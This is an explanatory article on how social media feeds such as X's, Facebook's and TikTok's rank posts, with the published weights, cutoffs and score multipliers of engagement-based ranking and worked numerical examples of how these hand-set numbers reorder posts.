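# Hand-set weights and cutoffs in engagement-based feed ranking, and their unintended effects

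## How a feed turns predicted reactions into a ranking

Most large social media platforms use engagement-based feed ranking to order posts for each user. For every available post, the platform predicts whether the user would like it, reply to it, share it, or watch it for some number of seconds. It multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, called the weight of that action, and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals appear near the top. Machine-learning models produce the predictions, but employees choose the weights and the cutoffs, which are fixed values at which the treatment of a post changes abruptly, such as a maximum age. Outsiders know some of these numbers, mainly from internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 and from material that Twitter, now X, has published since 2023.

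The order of posts matters because people see only some of them. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking feeds, its users were missing 70% of the posts in them, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2023).

### From candidate posts to a feed

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy compared Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit in a paper for the same institute. They found that all five platforms select an inventory of posts, rank it, and then assemble a feed from the ranked list.

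Facebook's version is fairly well documented because three of its managers described it publicly in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). The system first gathers every post that a friend, group or page has shared with the user since their last login. It adds older posts the user never saw, and posts the user did see that have since started a conversation among friends. For most people this comes to more than a thousand candidates. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500, so that larger and slower neural networks have fewer posts to score. This cut can be rough because it only has to select posts, not order them.

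X (2026) describes two sources of posts for its "For You" feed: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a retrieval model finds among everyone else's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts by blocked authors, posts the user has already seen, and posts older than a set age.

The system next predicts the user's actions on each remaining post. In Narayanan's summary, most such models base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Past behaviour is the main evidence. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. The predictions are still weak for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The models are useful in aggregate, across millions of users and posts.

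A separate step combines the predictions for each post into one score. At both Facebook and X, a post's score does not depend on which other candidates are in the pool. This makes the computation easier, but if a user often reacts to one prolific friend, all of that friend's posts will score highly and could fill the screen. So both companies adjust the scores or the order afterwards. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and applies a further adjustment to posts from accounts the user does not follow. Facebook adds rules that, for example, keep several videos from appearing in a row. Advertisements also go in at this stage, and the user then sees the top of the list.

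### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement here means any recorded user action on a post, whether deliberate, such as a like, reply or share, or passive, such as the number of seconds a video plays. Platforms use engagement as a proxy for goals they cannot measure directly. A platform funded by advertising wants people to keep coming back, and it may also want them to be satisfied, or want to avoid harming public debate.

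Engagement is an attractive proxy because it provides feedback quickly. A ranking system has to decide what to show one person at one moment, and, as Narayanan points out, engagement gives it feedback on every post, such as whether the user liked it, replied or scrolled past. Satisfaction doesn't provide feedback on each post. If a user deletes the app in June because it has come to feel like a waste of time, the company can't tell which of the thousands of posts she saw since January drove her away, or whether any one of them did. It could ask her opinion after each post, but Edelson and colleagues know of no platform that does so. Platforms do run surveys, but only on a small sample of posts.

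Companies can measure some slower effects with an A/B test, in which they give a changed version of the feed to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group with users who still have the old version. Because the groups are random, a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the change. The method works well for questions such as whether people open the app more often this week, but poorly for effects that take half a year to appear, since a platform makes many other changes in that time and can run only a few long experiments. Facebook ran one on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

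A/B testing fails in principle for civic effects because it assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. If a ranking change makes an election nastier, users who never received the change live through the same election, as do people without accounts. The measured difference between the groups could therefore be zero even if the change did harm.

There is decent evidence that ranking by predicted engagement serves the companies' own purposes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several of these platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In published experiments from 2020, a roughly chronological feed cut time spent by 20%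 on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ordinary feed's ranking includes many other terms. The experiments also measured effects on people only as viewers, not as posters.

A feed ranked by predicted reactions may not give users what they want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of X feeds led by Ziv Epstein. He thinks platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure, then treat it as if it were what people value.

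### The general formula

The score of a post is a weighted sum:

$$
s(u,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \hat{y}_i(u,p)
$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post, and *i* indexes the *k* kinds of action that the platform predicts. The prediction for action *i* is *ŷᵢ(u,p)*. It is usually a probability between 0 and 1 that this user will take the action if the post appears, but for watching or reading it can be an expected number of seconds. The platform multiplies each prediction by its weight, *wᵢ*, and *s(u,p)* is the post's score for that user.

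*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents that contain a formula of this kind, which uses the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time. X's documentation lists fifteen predicted actions. Four of them, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, show displeasure and carry negative weights, so a high chance of a report lowers a post's rank. The list has since grown, and the blog analysis *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in X's more recent code.

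Two posts with invented numbers show how the formula works. One is a friend's holiday photo, which the user will probably like and almost certainly not reply to. The other, a complaint about a local parking scheme, attracts fewer likes and more replies. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 3 | Score if a reply weighs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
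| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Raising the reply weight from 3 to 8 moves the complaint ahead of the photo into first place. The order flips at exactly 5. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns.

The score has no natural unit, and it is neither a probability nor a number of viewers. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a commentary on Twitter's code, Narayanan (2023) warns that doubling a post's score need not double its reach. The weights in the sum affect the order only through their proportions to one another, so multiplying all of them by ten would leave every feed unchanged.

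The weighted sum is the core of real ranking systems, but Cunningham and colleagues write that the full algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms, or weights that change with context. Facebook's general statement of its formula, which Social Media Today reproduced, puts subscripts on the weights as well as the predictions, so a weight could differ from case to case.

### Predictions, weights and team metrics

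Discussions of "the algorithm" tend to run together three things that have different origins and go wrong in different ways.

Engineers choose the prediction model's design and inputs, but the model learns from billions of past reactions to estimate, for example, that this user has a 4% chance of replying to the parking complaint. If the model assigns a 4% chance to a large number of posts and users reply to only 1% of them, its predictions are wrong, and more data or a better model may fix them.

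People set the weights, because records of past behaviour don't show whether a reply is worth three likes or eight. Narayanan notes that the code Twitter released in 2023 did not contain the weights because staff change them too often, so Twitter had to publish them separately. A larger release in August 2026 includes the parameters that weigh the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

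Around 2010, Facebook used a formula named EdgeRank, in which engineers programmed nearly everything by hand, including how close a user was to a post's author, how much a photo counted relative to a text post, and how fast a post aged. Machine learning has since taken over most of that work. X now claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its system, though the scoring step described in the same document still ends with a weighted sum.

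The composite metric is the number a team uses to judge whether a change succeeded. People confuse it with the ranking formula because both add up weighted actions, but the metric counts what users across a whole group actually did, after the fact. In the invented example, suppose the team raises the reply weight from 3 to 8 for a test group, which then produces 400 more replies and 1,500 fewer likes than the comparison group. If the team's metric gives one point for a like and five for a reply, the change gains 500 points and will probably go ahead. If a reply earns two points, the same results amount to a loss of 700 points. Facebook added to the confusion by using the name Meaningful Social Interactions for both a metric and the weighted sum in its ranking.

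A company usually uses several such measures at once. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions inside the ranking formula from the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature, which are typically changes in clicks, views and quality over a one- or two-week experiment. Teams also have six- to twelve-month goals, which they check against a holdout, a group of users who did not receive the new features. The highest-level measures are company-wide figures such as revenue or the number of people who use the platform each day. A claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could refer to any of these levels, and may be true of only some of them.

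### In what sense the weights are ad hoc

Milli and colleagues report that employees usually choose the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Facebook, for example, asks people whether a post was worth their time and gives more weight to the actions that go with a yes. The weights are still ad hoc in that neither theory nor data establishes one set of numbers as correct. Milli and colleagues found little formal research on how to choose weights and few guidelines for the people who have to do it.

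Choosing the weights is difficult partly for statistical reasons, even if a company's only goal is to keep the most users over the long run. Experiments could in theory find the best weights, but each would have to be large and last a long time, and there are too many combinations to try. Testing just three values for each of fifteen weights would take more than 14 million experiments. The alternative is to look in existing records for the actions that are correlated with staying on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this gives more precise but probably biased estimates, since people who write long comments may stay because they are devoted users, not because the feed showed them posts to comment on. Workshop participants reached no consensus on the best method.

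Practitioners instead use rules of thumb. Participants in the workshop broadly agreed that actions which take time, effort or intent do more for retention than casual ones, so a long comment should count for more than a short one, and a repost with added text for more than a bare repost. YouTube's shift from clicks towards watch time in 2012 fits this pattern. But these rules only put actions in order of importance. They don't help practitioners choose between a weight of 3 and a weight of 8, which was the only difference in the example above.

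Some researchers have tried to replace hand-set weights with a model that learns how each action relates to what users value. Milli and colleagues give two reasons why hand-set weights persist. First, staff can understand a weight and adjust it deliberately. Second, the automated methods generally can't account for how creators (anyone who posts in order to be seen) change what they post once they notice which actions raise a post's ranking. A person choosing weights can at least try to anticipate those changes.

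Better statistics would only partly settle how to set the weights, because the choice also depends on the feed's goal. Two teams with identical data could have good reason to give a reply different weights if one wants more daily visits and the other wants to show posts people are glad to have seen.

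## The published formulas and how to read a weight

Twitter published its ranking weights in the spring of 2023. Narayanan wrote in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. X released a new set of weights on 13 August 2026. A TikTok formula has also leaked, but without its numbers.

### Twitter's weights of 2023

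According to ernests, in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter's main code held placeholders of 0.0 for the weights, and the real values stood in a document that accompanied the company's machine-learning code. The formula had ten terms, which Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* lists with their definitions:

| What the viewer might do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
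| Reply to it | 13.5 |
| Reply, and have the author engage with the reply | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation under the post and like or reply to something | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less of this, or mute or block the author | -74 |
| Report the post | -369 |

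These are revised values. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported that Twitter had overwritten its first version. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early reading by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), put a reply at 27 retweets, while the revised list puts it at 13.5. Either Twitter halved the weight soon after the release, or CSMaP's figure was in likes, since a reply's revised weight is 27 times that of a like.

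Some actions overlap, such as a reply that the author answers, which belongs to two rows of the table. The formula adds both. Suppose a post has a 2% chance of a reply and its author answers a quarter of all replies. The reply term adds 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.27 and the answered-reply term adds 0.005 × 75 = 0.375, for a total of 0.645. The total would be only 0.27 if the model predicted that the author would answer no replies, and 1.77 if it predicted an answer to every reply. Twitter's formula therefore favoured authors who answered replies, and the weight of 13.5 alone doesn't show by how much.

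### The leaked TikTok formula

Written out, the TikTok formula that Milli and colleagues cite is

$$
s = P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}
$$

The weights in TikTok's formula appear only as symbols, written *V*. The formula shows that TikTok counted how long a video plays separately from whether it plays at all, but outsiders cannot calculate from it how many seconds of playing time offset a lost like.

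### X's weights of August 2026

X released code for its feed in January and May 2026 but withheld the weights. helloai wrote in *X just open sourced its algorithm* that any ranking of the actions by importance was "informed guesswork" at that stage. Two sources give the same figure for every August weight they both list: *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), written for a Russian security news site, and *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), from a marketing firm.

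| What the viewer might do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote the post | 5 |
| Send it by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share it with the ordinary share function | 2 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Like it | 0.5 |
| Click on it | 0.4 |
| Open a link in it | 0.2 |
| Expand a photo, or open a video | 0.05 each |
| View it, per second | 0.004 |
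| Open the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | -31.2 |
| Mark it "not interested" | -43.2 |
| Mute the author | -58.8 |
| Report the post | -234 |

A weight of 0 means X makes the prediction but leaves it out of the score. An employee could bring profile visits back into the ranking by editing one number.

Likes and reposts have the same weights in 2026 as in 2023, but the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5. Most of the other weights can't be safely compared because their definitions changed. In 2023, the weight of 12 for profile visits applied only if the viewer also liked or replied to something, whereas the 2026 weight of 0 is for the visit alone. Muting, blocking and asking to see less shared a single weight of -74 in 2023 and now have separate weights. The 2026 list also adds viewing time. Narayanan had welcomed its absence in 2023, arguing that a feed optimised for viewing time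 promotes posts that people can't help staring at but would never repost.

A reply usually weighs 5, but X adds 15 for an original post if the viewer and the poster follow each other, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The reply then weighs 20, as much as a copied link.

X has since changed some of the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that in early December 2026 the weight was 0.708 for a like and 0.274 for a click. It also reports that X had lowered the weight for "not interested" in steps from -43.2 to -55.72 and had not changed the weights for mutes, blocks and reports. These figures come from one person's AI-assisted reading of the code, so they are less reliable than the August ones.

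### Exchange rates between probabilities

Since only the proportions between weights affect the order, each weight has to be read against another. With the August numbers, a reply weighs ten times as much as a like. If the predicted chance of a reply rises by one percentage point, the score rises by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The chance of a like would have to rise by ten percentage points to add the same amount. In general, a change in the prediction for action *j* has the same effect as this change in the prediction for action *i*:

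$$
\Delta \hat{y}_i = \frac{w_j}{w_i}\,\Delta \hat{y}_j
$$

In this sense the weights set exchange rates. They fix how much of one probability the ranking will give up for some of another.

It is hard to tell whether X has become stricter about unwanted posts because the penalty for "not interested" has become lighter relative to likes but heavier relative to new followers. Mick summarizes the December update as giving "not interested" a larger penalty, which is true of the week he describes. Since August, though, the like weight has risen faster than the penalty. One percentage point of "not interested" offset 86.4 percentage points of likes in August and 78.7 in December. The weight for new followers stayed at 4, so the rate for them rose from 10.8 to 13.9.

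The weights also imply exchange rates between different units, such as seconds and likes. At 0.004 per second, 125 seconds of expected viewing add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives this figure but warns against treating it as a fact about behaviour, because any rescaling inside the model would change how much a predicted second adds.

According to a comment above the weights in the source file, reported by Foreground Digital, the numbers reflect both how much X values an action and how often the action happens. The weights alone therefore don't show what X values. Copying a link may have a weight of 20 partly because few people do it. A mute counts for almost twice as much as a block, although blocking is the more drastic step, perhaps because X objects more to mutes or because mutes are rarer. Outsiders would need the frequencies to tell,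 and X has published only the combined numbers.

### The 468 likes

The weight of a report is 468 times the weight of a like. Within a day of the August release, people were sharing this ratio in the mistaken belief that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post." The trade publication Social Media Today made a milder version of the mistake by listing the weights as points per action, as though a post earned five points for each reply.

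When X decides whether to show a post to a particular user, its weighted sum uses the chance that she will like it and the chance that she will report it. The sum contains no counts. If the post already has 300 likes and two reports, they can affect the sum only indirectly, through what the model learns from them about how she might react.

On 14 August X added a note to the code to correct the misreading. Antipov summarises it: the weights multiply probabilities, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would leave reports with no influence at all. The note makes it possible to work out roughly how much reports matter. Let the average chance of a like be *p*. The average chance of a report is then below *p*/1000, and the ratio of the two terms in the score is at most

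$$
\frac{234 \times p/1000}{0.5 \times p} = 0.468
$$

On average, then, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds, and the figure that looked alarming is smaller by a factor of a thousand.

The number 468 still correctly describes a trade-off between expected likes and expected reports. Suppose the predictions are accurate, and X has to choose between two posts for each of a million viewers. Adding up the predicted probabilities over these viewers gives the expected number of likes and reports. If nothing else differs, ranking by the formula means losing up to 468 expected likes to avoid one expected report. This trade-off applies when X chooses among posts, before anyone has reacted, and isn't a penalty for reports a post later receives. The distinction is easy to miss. Foreground Digital opens its article by insisting that the algorithm predicts and doesn't count,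 but a few paragraphs later writes that one report outweighs a big pile of likes.

The worry behind the misreading is that a hostile group could bury a post by reporting it together. Antipov relays X's account that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. If so, members of a group chat who open a link to a post and report it should have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is rightly more cautious. The formula subtracts nothing for each report, but coordinated reports could still influence the model's training or trigger moderation systems outside the formula.

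### Base rates and spread

The average frequency of an action, its base rate, determines how much a term adds to a typical score. It doesn't determine how much the term affects the order. The difference between two posts' scores is

$$
s(A) - s(B) = \sum_i w_i \left[\hat{y}_i(A) - \hat{y}_i(B)\right]
$$

so a prediction matters only to the extent that it differs between the posts. If a user were equally likely to copy the link of every post in her feed, X could raise that weight from 20 to 2,000 and every post would stay where it was.

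You can roughly measure a term's influence on the order by multiplying its weight by the standard deviation of its predictions (their typical distance from the average). This table uses X's weights from August. The other figures are invented, except that reports really are more than a thousand times rarer than likes.

| Action | Weight | Average probability | Average contribution | Spread of the probability | Weight × spread (size) |
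|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| Report | -234 | 0.00004 | -0.009 | 0.00008 | 0.019 |

A copied link has forty times the weight of a like but, with these figures, less than a third of a like's influence on the order of posts. Reports take only 0.009 off the average score but have almost as much influence as likes, because the predicted chance of a report is close to zero for most posts and much higher for a few. The large penalty therefore has very little effect on most posts but can move an unusual one far down the feed. A post with a predicted 0.1% chance of a report loses 0.234, as much as a 47% chance of a like would add.

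How much a weight affects a person's feed depends on how much the predictions for that action vary among the posts competing to appear there. Someone who has never copied a link probably gets low predictions for that action on every post, so its weight, the largest positive one in X's formula, has almost no effect on what she sees. The same weight may shape the feed of a user who often forwards posts to friends.

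Predictions can also move together, which complicates the picture. The variance of the whole score, which is the square of its spread, is

$$
\mathrm{Var}(s) = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)
$$

where *σᵢ* is the spread of prediction *i* and the covariance measures how far two predictions rise and fall in step. Take the reply and report rows of the table. If the two predictions are unrelated, together they spread the scores by about 0.035. If the posts that provoke replies are exactly the ones that provoke reports, the penalty cancels most of the reward and the spread falls to 0.011. The reply weight is 5 in both cases, but it has much less effect on the feed in the second.

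A more accurate model can change an action's influence even if its weight stays the same. In October 2026 Elon Musk, the owner of X, announced a ranking model that should predict viewing time more accurately. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much influence it will have relative to other signals. A weak model predicts close to the average viewing time for most posts, say six seconds. A stronger one might predict two seconds for some posts and twenty for others. At August's weight of 0.004 per second, that 18-second difference changes the score by 0.072, enough to outweigh a 14-percentage-point difference in the predicted chance of a like.

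### How two posts change places

This example applies the August weights to two invented posts. The user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For post B, those chances are 4% and 2%. She has a 0.1% chance of copying the link to each post, and the example sets every other prediction to zero to keep the sum short.

$$
\begin{aligned}
s(A) &= 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.005 \times 5 + 0.001 \times 20 = 0.095 \\
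s(B) &= 0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 5 + 0.001 \times 20 = 0.140
\end{aligned}
$$

Post B ranks first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like post A. Copied links make up about a fifth of A's score, but they don't affect the ranking because they add 0.02 to both scores.

To find the reply weight at which the posts tie, set the scores equal and solve for it. With likes and replies as the only predictions that differ, the flip point is

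$$
w^*_{\text{reply}} = w_{\text{like}} \times \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{like}}(A) - \hat{y}_{\text{like}}(B)}{\hat{y}_{\text{reply}}(B) - \hat{y}_{\text{reply}}(A)} = 0.5 \times \frac{0.06}{0.015} = 2
$$

If a reply's weight is below 2, post A ranks first. A team that thought a reply was worth three likes would set the weight at 1.5, and the user would see A first. X's staff chose a weight that makes a reply count as much as ten likes, so she sees B first.

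This pair is fairly robust, because the reply weight would have to fall by 60% to reverse the order. Other pairs are more sensitive. If the chance of a reply to B were 1.15%, the flip point would be about 4.6, and lowering the weight from 5 to 4.5 would put A ahead. Any pair in which one post is likelier to get likes and the other is likelier to get replies has its own flip point, and moving the reply weight past that point reverses the pair's order. Flip points also depend on the like weight. Raising it to the 0.708 that Mick reports shifts the original pair's flip point from 2 to 2.8.

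The gap of 0.045 between A and B can also close through terms that the example left at zero. With the August weights, any one of these differences would be enough to produce a tie:

| Difference between the posts | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Expected viewing time, longer for A | 11.25 seconds |
| Chance of "not interested", higher for B | 0.10 percentage points |
| Chance of a report, higher for B | 0.019 percentage points |

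The difference in the last row is about two reports per ten thousand views. The model has to estimate differences that small from very few examples, and the weight of -234 magnifies any error. If the model overestimates the chance of a report on B by 0.02 percentage points, the user sees A first. By comparison, it could overestimate the chance of a reply to B by nearly a full percentage point before the order changed.

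X's bonus for mutual follows can also reverse the order of the two posts. If the user and A's author follow each other, but she and B's author do not, the reply weight is 20 for A and 5 for B. Post A then scores 0.170 and ranks first, although the user is still four times as likely to reply to B.

### X's claim to have removed hand-engineering

The claim that X has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" dates from its January 2026 release, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The claim is plausible for the predictions but wrong for the ranking as a whole.

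In machine learning, a feature is an input to a model, and a hand-engineered feature is one that a person designed, such as a score for how close the user is to a post's author. X now uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and feeds it the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions. The transformer learns from this history which posts the user is likely to react to, so engineers don't have to define closeness first. X's statement fits this part of the system.

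The weighted sum that follows still depends on configured constants. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* quotes the code from X's repository, which has a named constant for each of 18 actions, such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT for a like and REPLY_WEIGHT for a reply. The January and May releases contained this arithmetic even as X was advertising the end of manual design, but readers couldn't see the constants' values until August.

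The transformer could not learn these constants by predicting reactions, because past behaviour doesn't show how many likes a reply is worth. If X changed the reply weight from 5 to 2, the predictions for posts A and B would be as accurate as before, but the two posts would tie.

X has not published how it chooses the constants, but the pattern of changes suggests that people, rather than an automatic procedure, do much of the choosing. Mick lists the successive values for "not interested" as -43.2, -47.52, -52.272, -53.07 and -55.72. The first two steps increase the weight's magnitude by exactly 10%, and the last by 5% after rounding, which looks like someone adjusting the value by hand and checking the effect. Less regular values, such as 0.708 for a like, may come from an experiment or a statistical fit, but someone at X still had to choose the goal of that experiment or fit.

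Since the August release, X has also written new rules about when a prediction counts. Mick found labels for posts that ask for replies, shares or clicks. X describes the reply label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." In effect, the reply weight for these posts is zero. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code. An AI system attaches the labels, but the rule that solicited replies don't count is hand-made, and is the kind of rule that X's statement covers with its other phrase, "most heuristics".

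## Cutoffs, multipliers and caps

A small change to a weight changes each post's score only slightly, but two nearly identical posts on opposite sides of a cutoff can get very different treatment. Platforms use cutoffs to define what counts as an action, to decide which posts may compete for a place in the feed, and to demote posts that look like spam. They also apply multipliers to whole scores, usually based on a yes-or-no condition such as whether the user follows the author.

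### Cutoffs that define an action

X predicts the chance of a "video quality view", its term for properly watching a video, and gives it a weight of 0.05. The weight applies only above a minimum length, which *X published the real rules of reach* puts at ten seconds. Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, third-party documentation that quotes X's January 2026 code, gives the rule as a step function of the video's length *ℓ*:

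$$
w_{\text{video}}(\ell) =
\begin{cases}
0.05 & \text{if } \ell > 10 \text{ seconds} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose two nearly identical clips last 9.9 and 10.1 seconds, the user has a 60% chance of properly watching either, and all the other predictions add 0.050 to each score. The shorter clip scores 0.050 and the longer one 0.050 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.080. The extra 0.2 seconds raises the score as much as a six-percentage-point increase in the chance of a like. Making the clip a minute long would add nothing more through this term.

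X has a video's length before it ranks the post, so the jump takes full effect. A cutoff in the user's behaviour has a more gradual effect, because the model can only predict the chance that the user will pass it. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a weight of 10 to opening the conversation under a post and staying for at least two minutes. Suppose everyone who sees either of two posts opens the conversation. On the first post, they all stay for 110 seconds. On the second, 30% stay for three minutes and the rest leave after five seconds, an average of 57.5 seconds. If the model's predictions are accurate, the first post gets almost nothing for this action and the second gets 0.30 × 10 = 3 points, although viewers stayed nearly twice as long on the first.

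X's current formula avoids this jump. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the formula gives a weight of 0 to the yes-or-no prediction of whether the user lingers and counts predicted seconds instead. The scores for predicted stays of 119 and 121 seconds now differ by only 0.008 points.

The cutoff for a public view count can differ from those used in ranking. Facebook counts a video view after three seconds in the figures it reports to creators and advertisers, but its ranking doesn't necessarily use that cutoff.

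### Eligibility limits

Some cutoffs determine whether a post is ranked at all. According to Antipov, X removes posts older than 48 hours before ranking. A post that is 47 hours and 59 minutes old with a score of 0.140 could therefore top the feed, while one published two minutes earlier that would have the same score could not appear. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found separate age limits for different sources of posts, so the 48-hour limit may not apply to every source.

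Platforms also cap how many posts advance through ranking. X gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps the 50 with the highest scores and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case later safety checks remove some posts. The post in 51st place is dropped even if its score is only a thousandth of a point below the 50th post's. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a similar cap, where only the top 200 videos get relevance scores.

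X's new-author boost applies only to posts that are no more than 24 hours old, have fewer than 1,000 impressions, and come from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. X can raise one eligible post in a user's feed to roughly the score of the posts in 15th and 16th place. Suppose that score is 0.060 and a new author's post would score 0.010 without the boost. If the author has 999 followers, the post could reach the upper half of the feed, but if the author has 1,001, it stays at 0.010 and probably misses the top 50.

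Only one eligible post per feed gets the boost, so most gain nothing from it, and it ends when the post reaches 1,000 impressions. Even so, it works in the opposite direction from an older rule that put small accounts at a disadvantage. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that one source of recommendations in Twitter's earlier code ignored any post with fewer than 16 engagements.

An eligibility limit can also depend on the viewer. Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* describes a filter that X added on 14 August 2026 for Brazil's elections. Under the filter, posts from accounts notified to Brazil's electoral court can appear in their followers' "For You" feeds but not in anyone else's.

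### Classifier cutoffs that trigger demotion

A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a post is to belong to some category, such as spam. The platform chooses a cutoff *t* and demotes posts whose estimate *q* reaches it. If the demotion removes a share *d* of the score, the new score is

$$
s'(p) =
\begin{cases}
s(p) & \text{if } q(p) < t \\
(1-d)\,s(p) & \text{if } q(p) \ge t
\end{cases}
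$$

Suppose a feed cuts a post's ranking score by 90% when a classifier puts its probability of being spam above 80%. Two posts both score 0.140, but the classifier puts one at 79% and the other at 81%. The first keeps its score and the second drops to 0.014, even though the two-point difference may be only classifier error.

The platform could instead multiply each score by 1 − *q*. The two posts would then score 0.029 and 0.027, which is more consistent. But a harmless post with a 5% estimate would lose 5% of its score, and the platform would slightly demote almost every post.

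Lowering the cutoff for spam catches more spam but also more innocent posts. X accepts more of these mistakes when it recommends posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the viewer follows the author. One of X's spam labels comes from a classifier tuned to miss as little spam as possible, and it hides a post from everyone except the author's followers. An author whose posts get this label still gets reactions from regular readers but stops reaching new ones.

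Outsiders can't see where many of these cutoffs are set. The anonymous guide *What's missing* notes that X replaced several severity cutoffs in the published code with 9.99. X also withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule violations. Business Standard reports that it did so to stop bad actors from getting around them. Secrecy makes it harder to write spam that stays just under a cutoff, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cutoff is sensible.

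The code that handles spam in replies is more open, and *Demoted, but not labelled*, by onyxdigital, traces its cutoffs. One check for coordinated spam skips replies under posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. A second cutoff, at 15,000 followers, determines which system examines a reply. If either the original post's author or the account receiving the reply has more than 15,000 followers, a Grok model can grade the reply from 0 to 3. A grade of 0 sets the reply's ranking score to zero and normally adds a label to the reply.

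Government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score are exempt from the label, but X still writes the zero for them. An exempt account could therefore lose reach without being labeled. X's new transparency tool reports labels, so it probably can't show these cases, though onyxdigital had not seen the tool's output. The analysis covers one version of the code and can't establish how often the exemption matters.

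### Multipliers on the whole score

After adding up the weighted predictions, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. Before the reduction, such a post therefore needs a score a third higher to match a post from a followed account. X applies the same factor to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so only their original posts are exempt.

A second multiplier keeps one author from filling the feed. If *k* posts by the same author already rank higher in the batch, X multiplies the next one by

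$$
m_k = (1-f)\,r^k + f
$$

where *r* is the decay, 0.5, and *f* is the floor, 0.25. The first post keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% of it, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The share approaches 25% but never falls below it. It's easy to misread the settings as halving the score each time, but only the part above the floor halves.

This multiplier can create a large gap between two posts with nearly equal scores. If an author's posts score 0.200 and 0.198, the first keeps its score and the second drops to 0.124. If a slightly different prediction had put the second post at 0.201, the first would have been reduced instead. The multiplier applies only to posts in the same batch, so an author who spreads posts over the day may avoid it.

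The multipliers compound. In the earlier example, post B beat post A by 0.140 to 0.095. If B comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.105 and it still wins. If it is also that stranger's second post in the batch, its score falls to 0.066 and it loses, even though the user's predicted reactions haven't changed.

X kept both of these hand-set rules when it replaced most of its prediction system. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* found the same 33% hurdle for strangers and the same sequence for repeated authors in the earlier code. The 2023 code also favoured subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid tier. According to CSMaP, it multiplied their scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else, so among followers a subscriber needed only a quarter of a non-subscriber's original score to tie.

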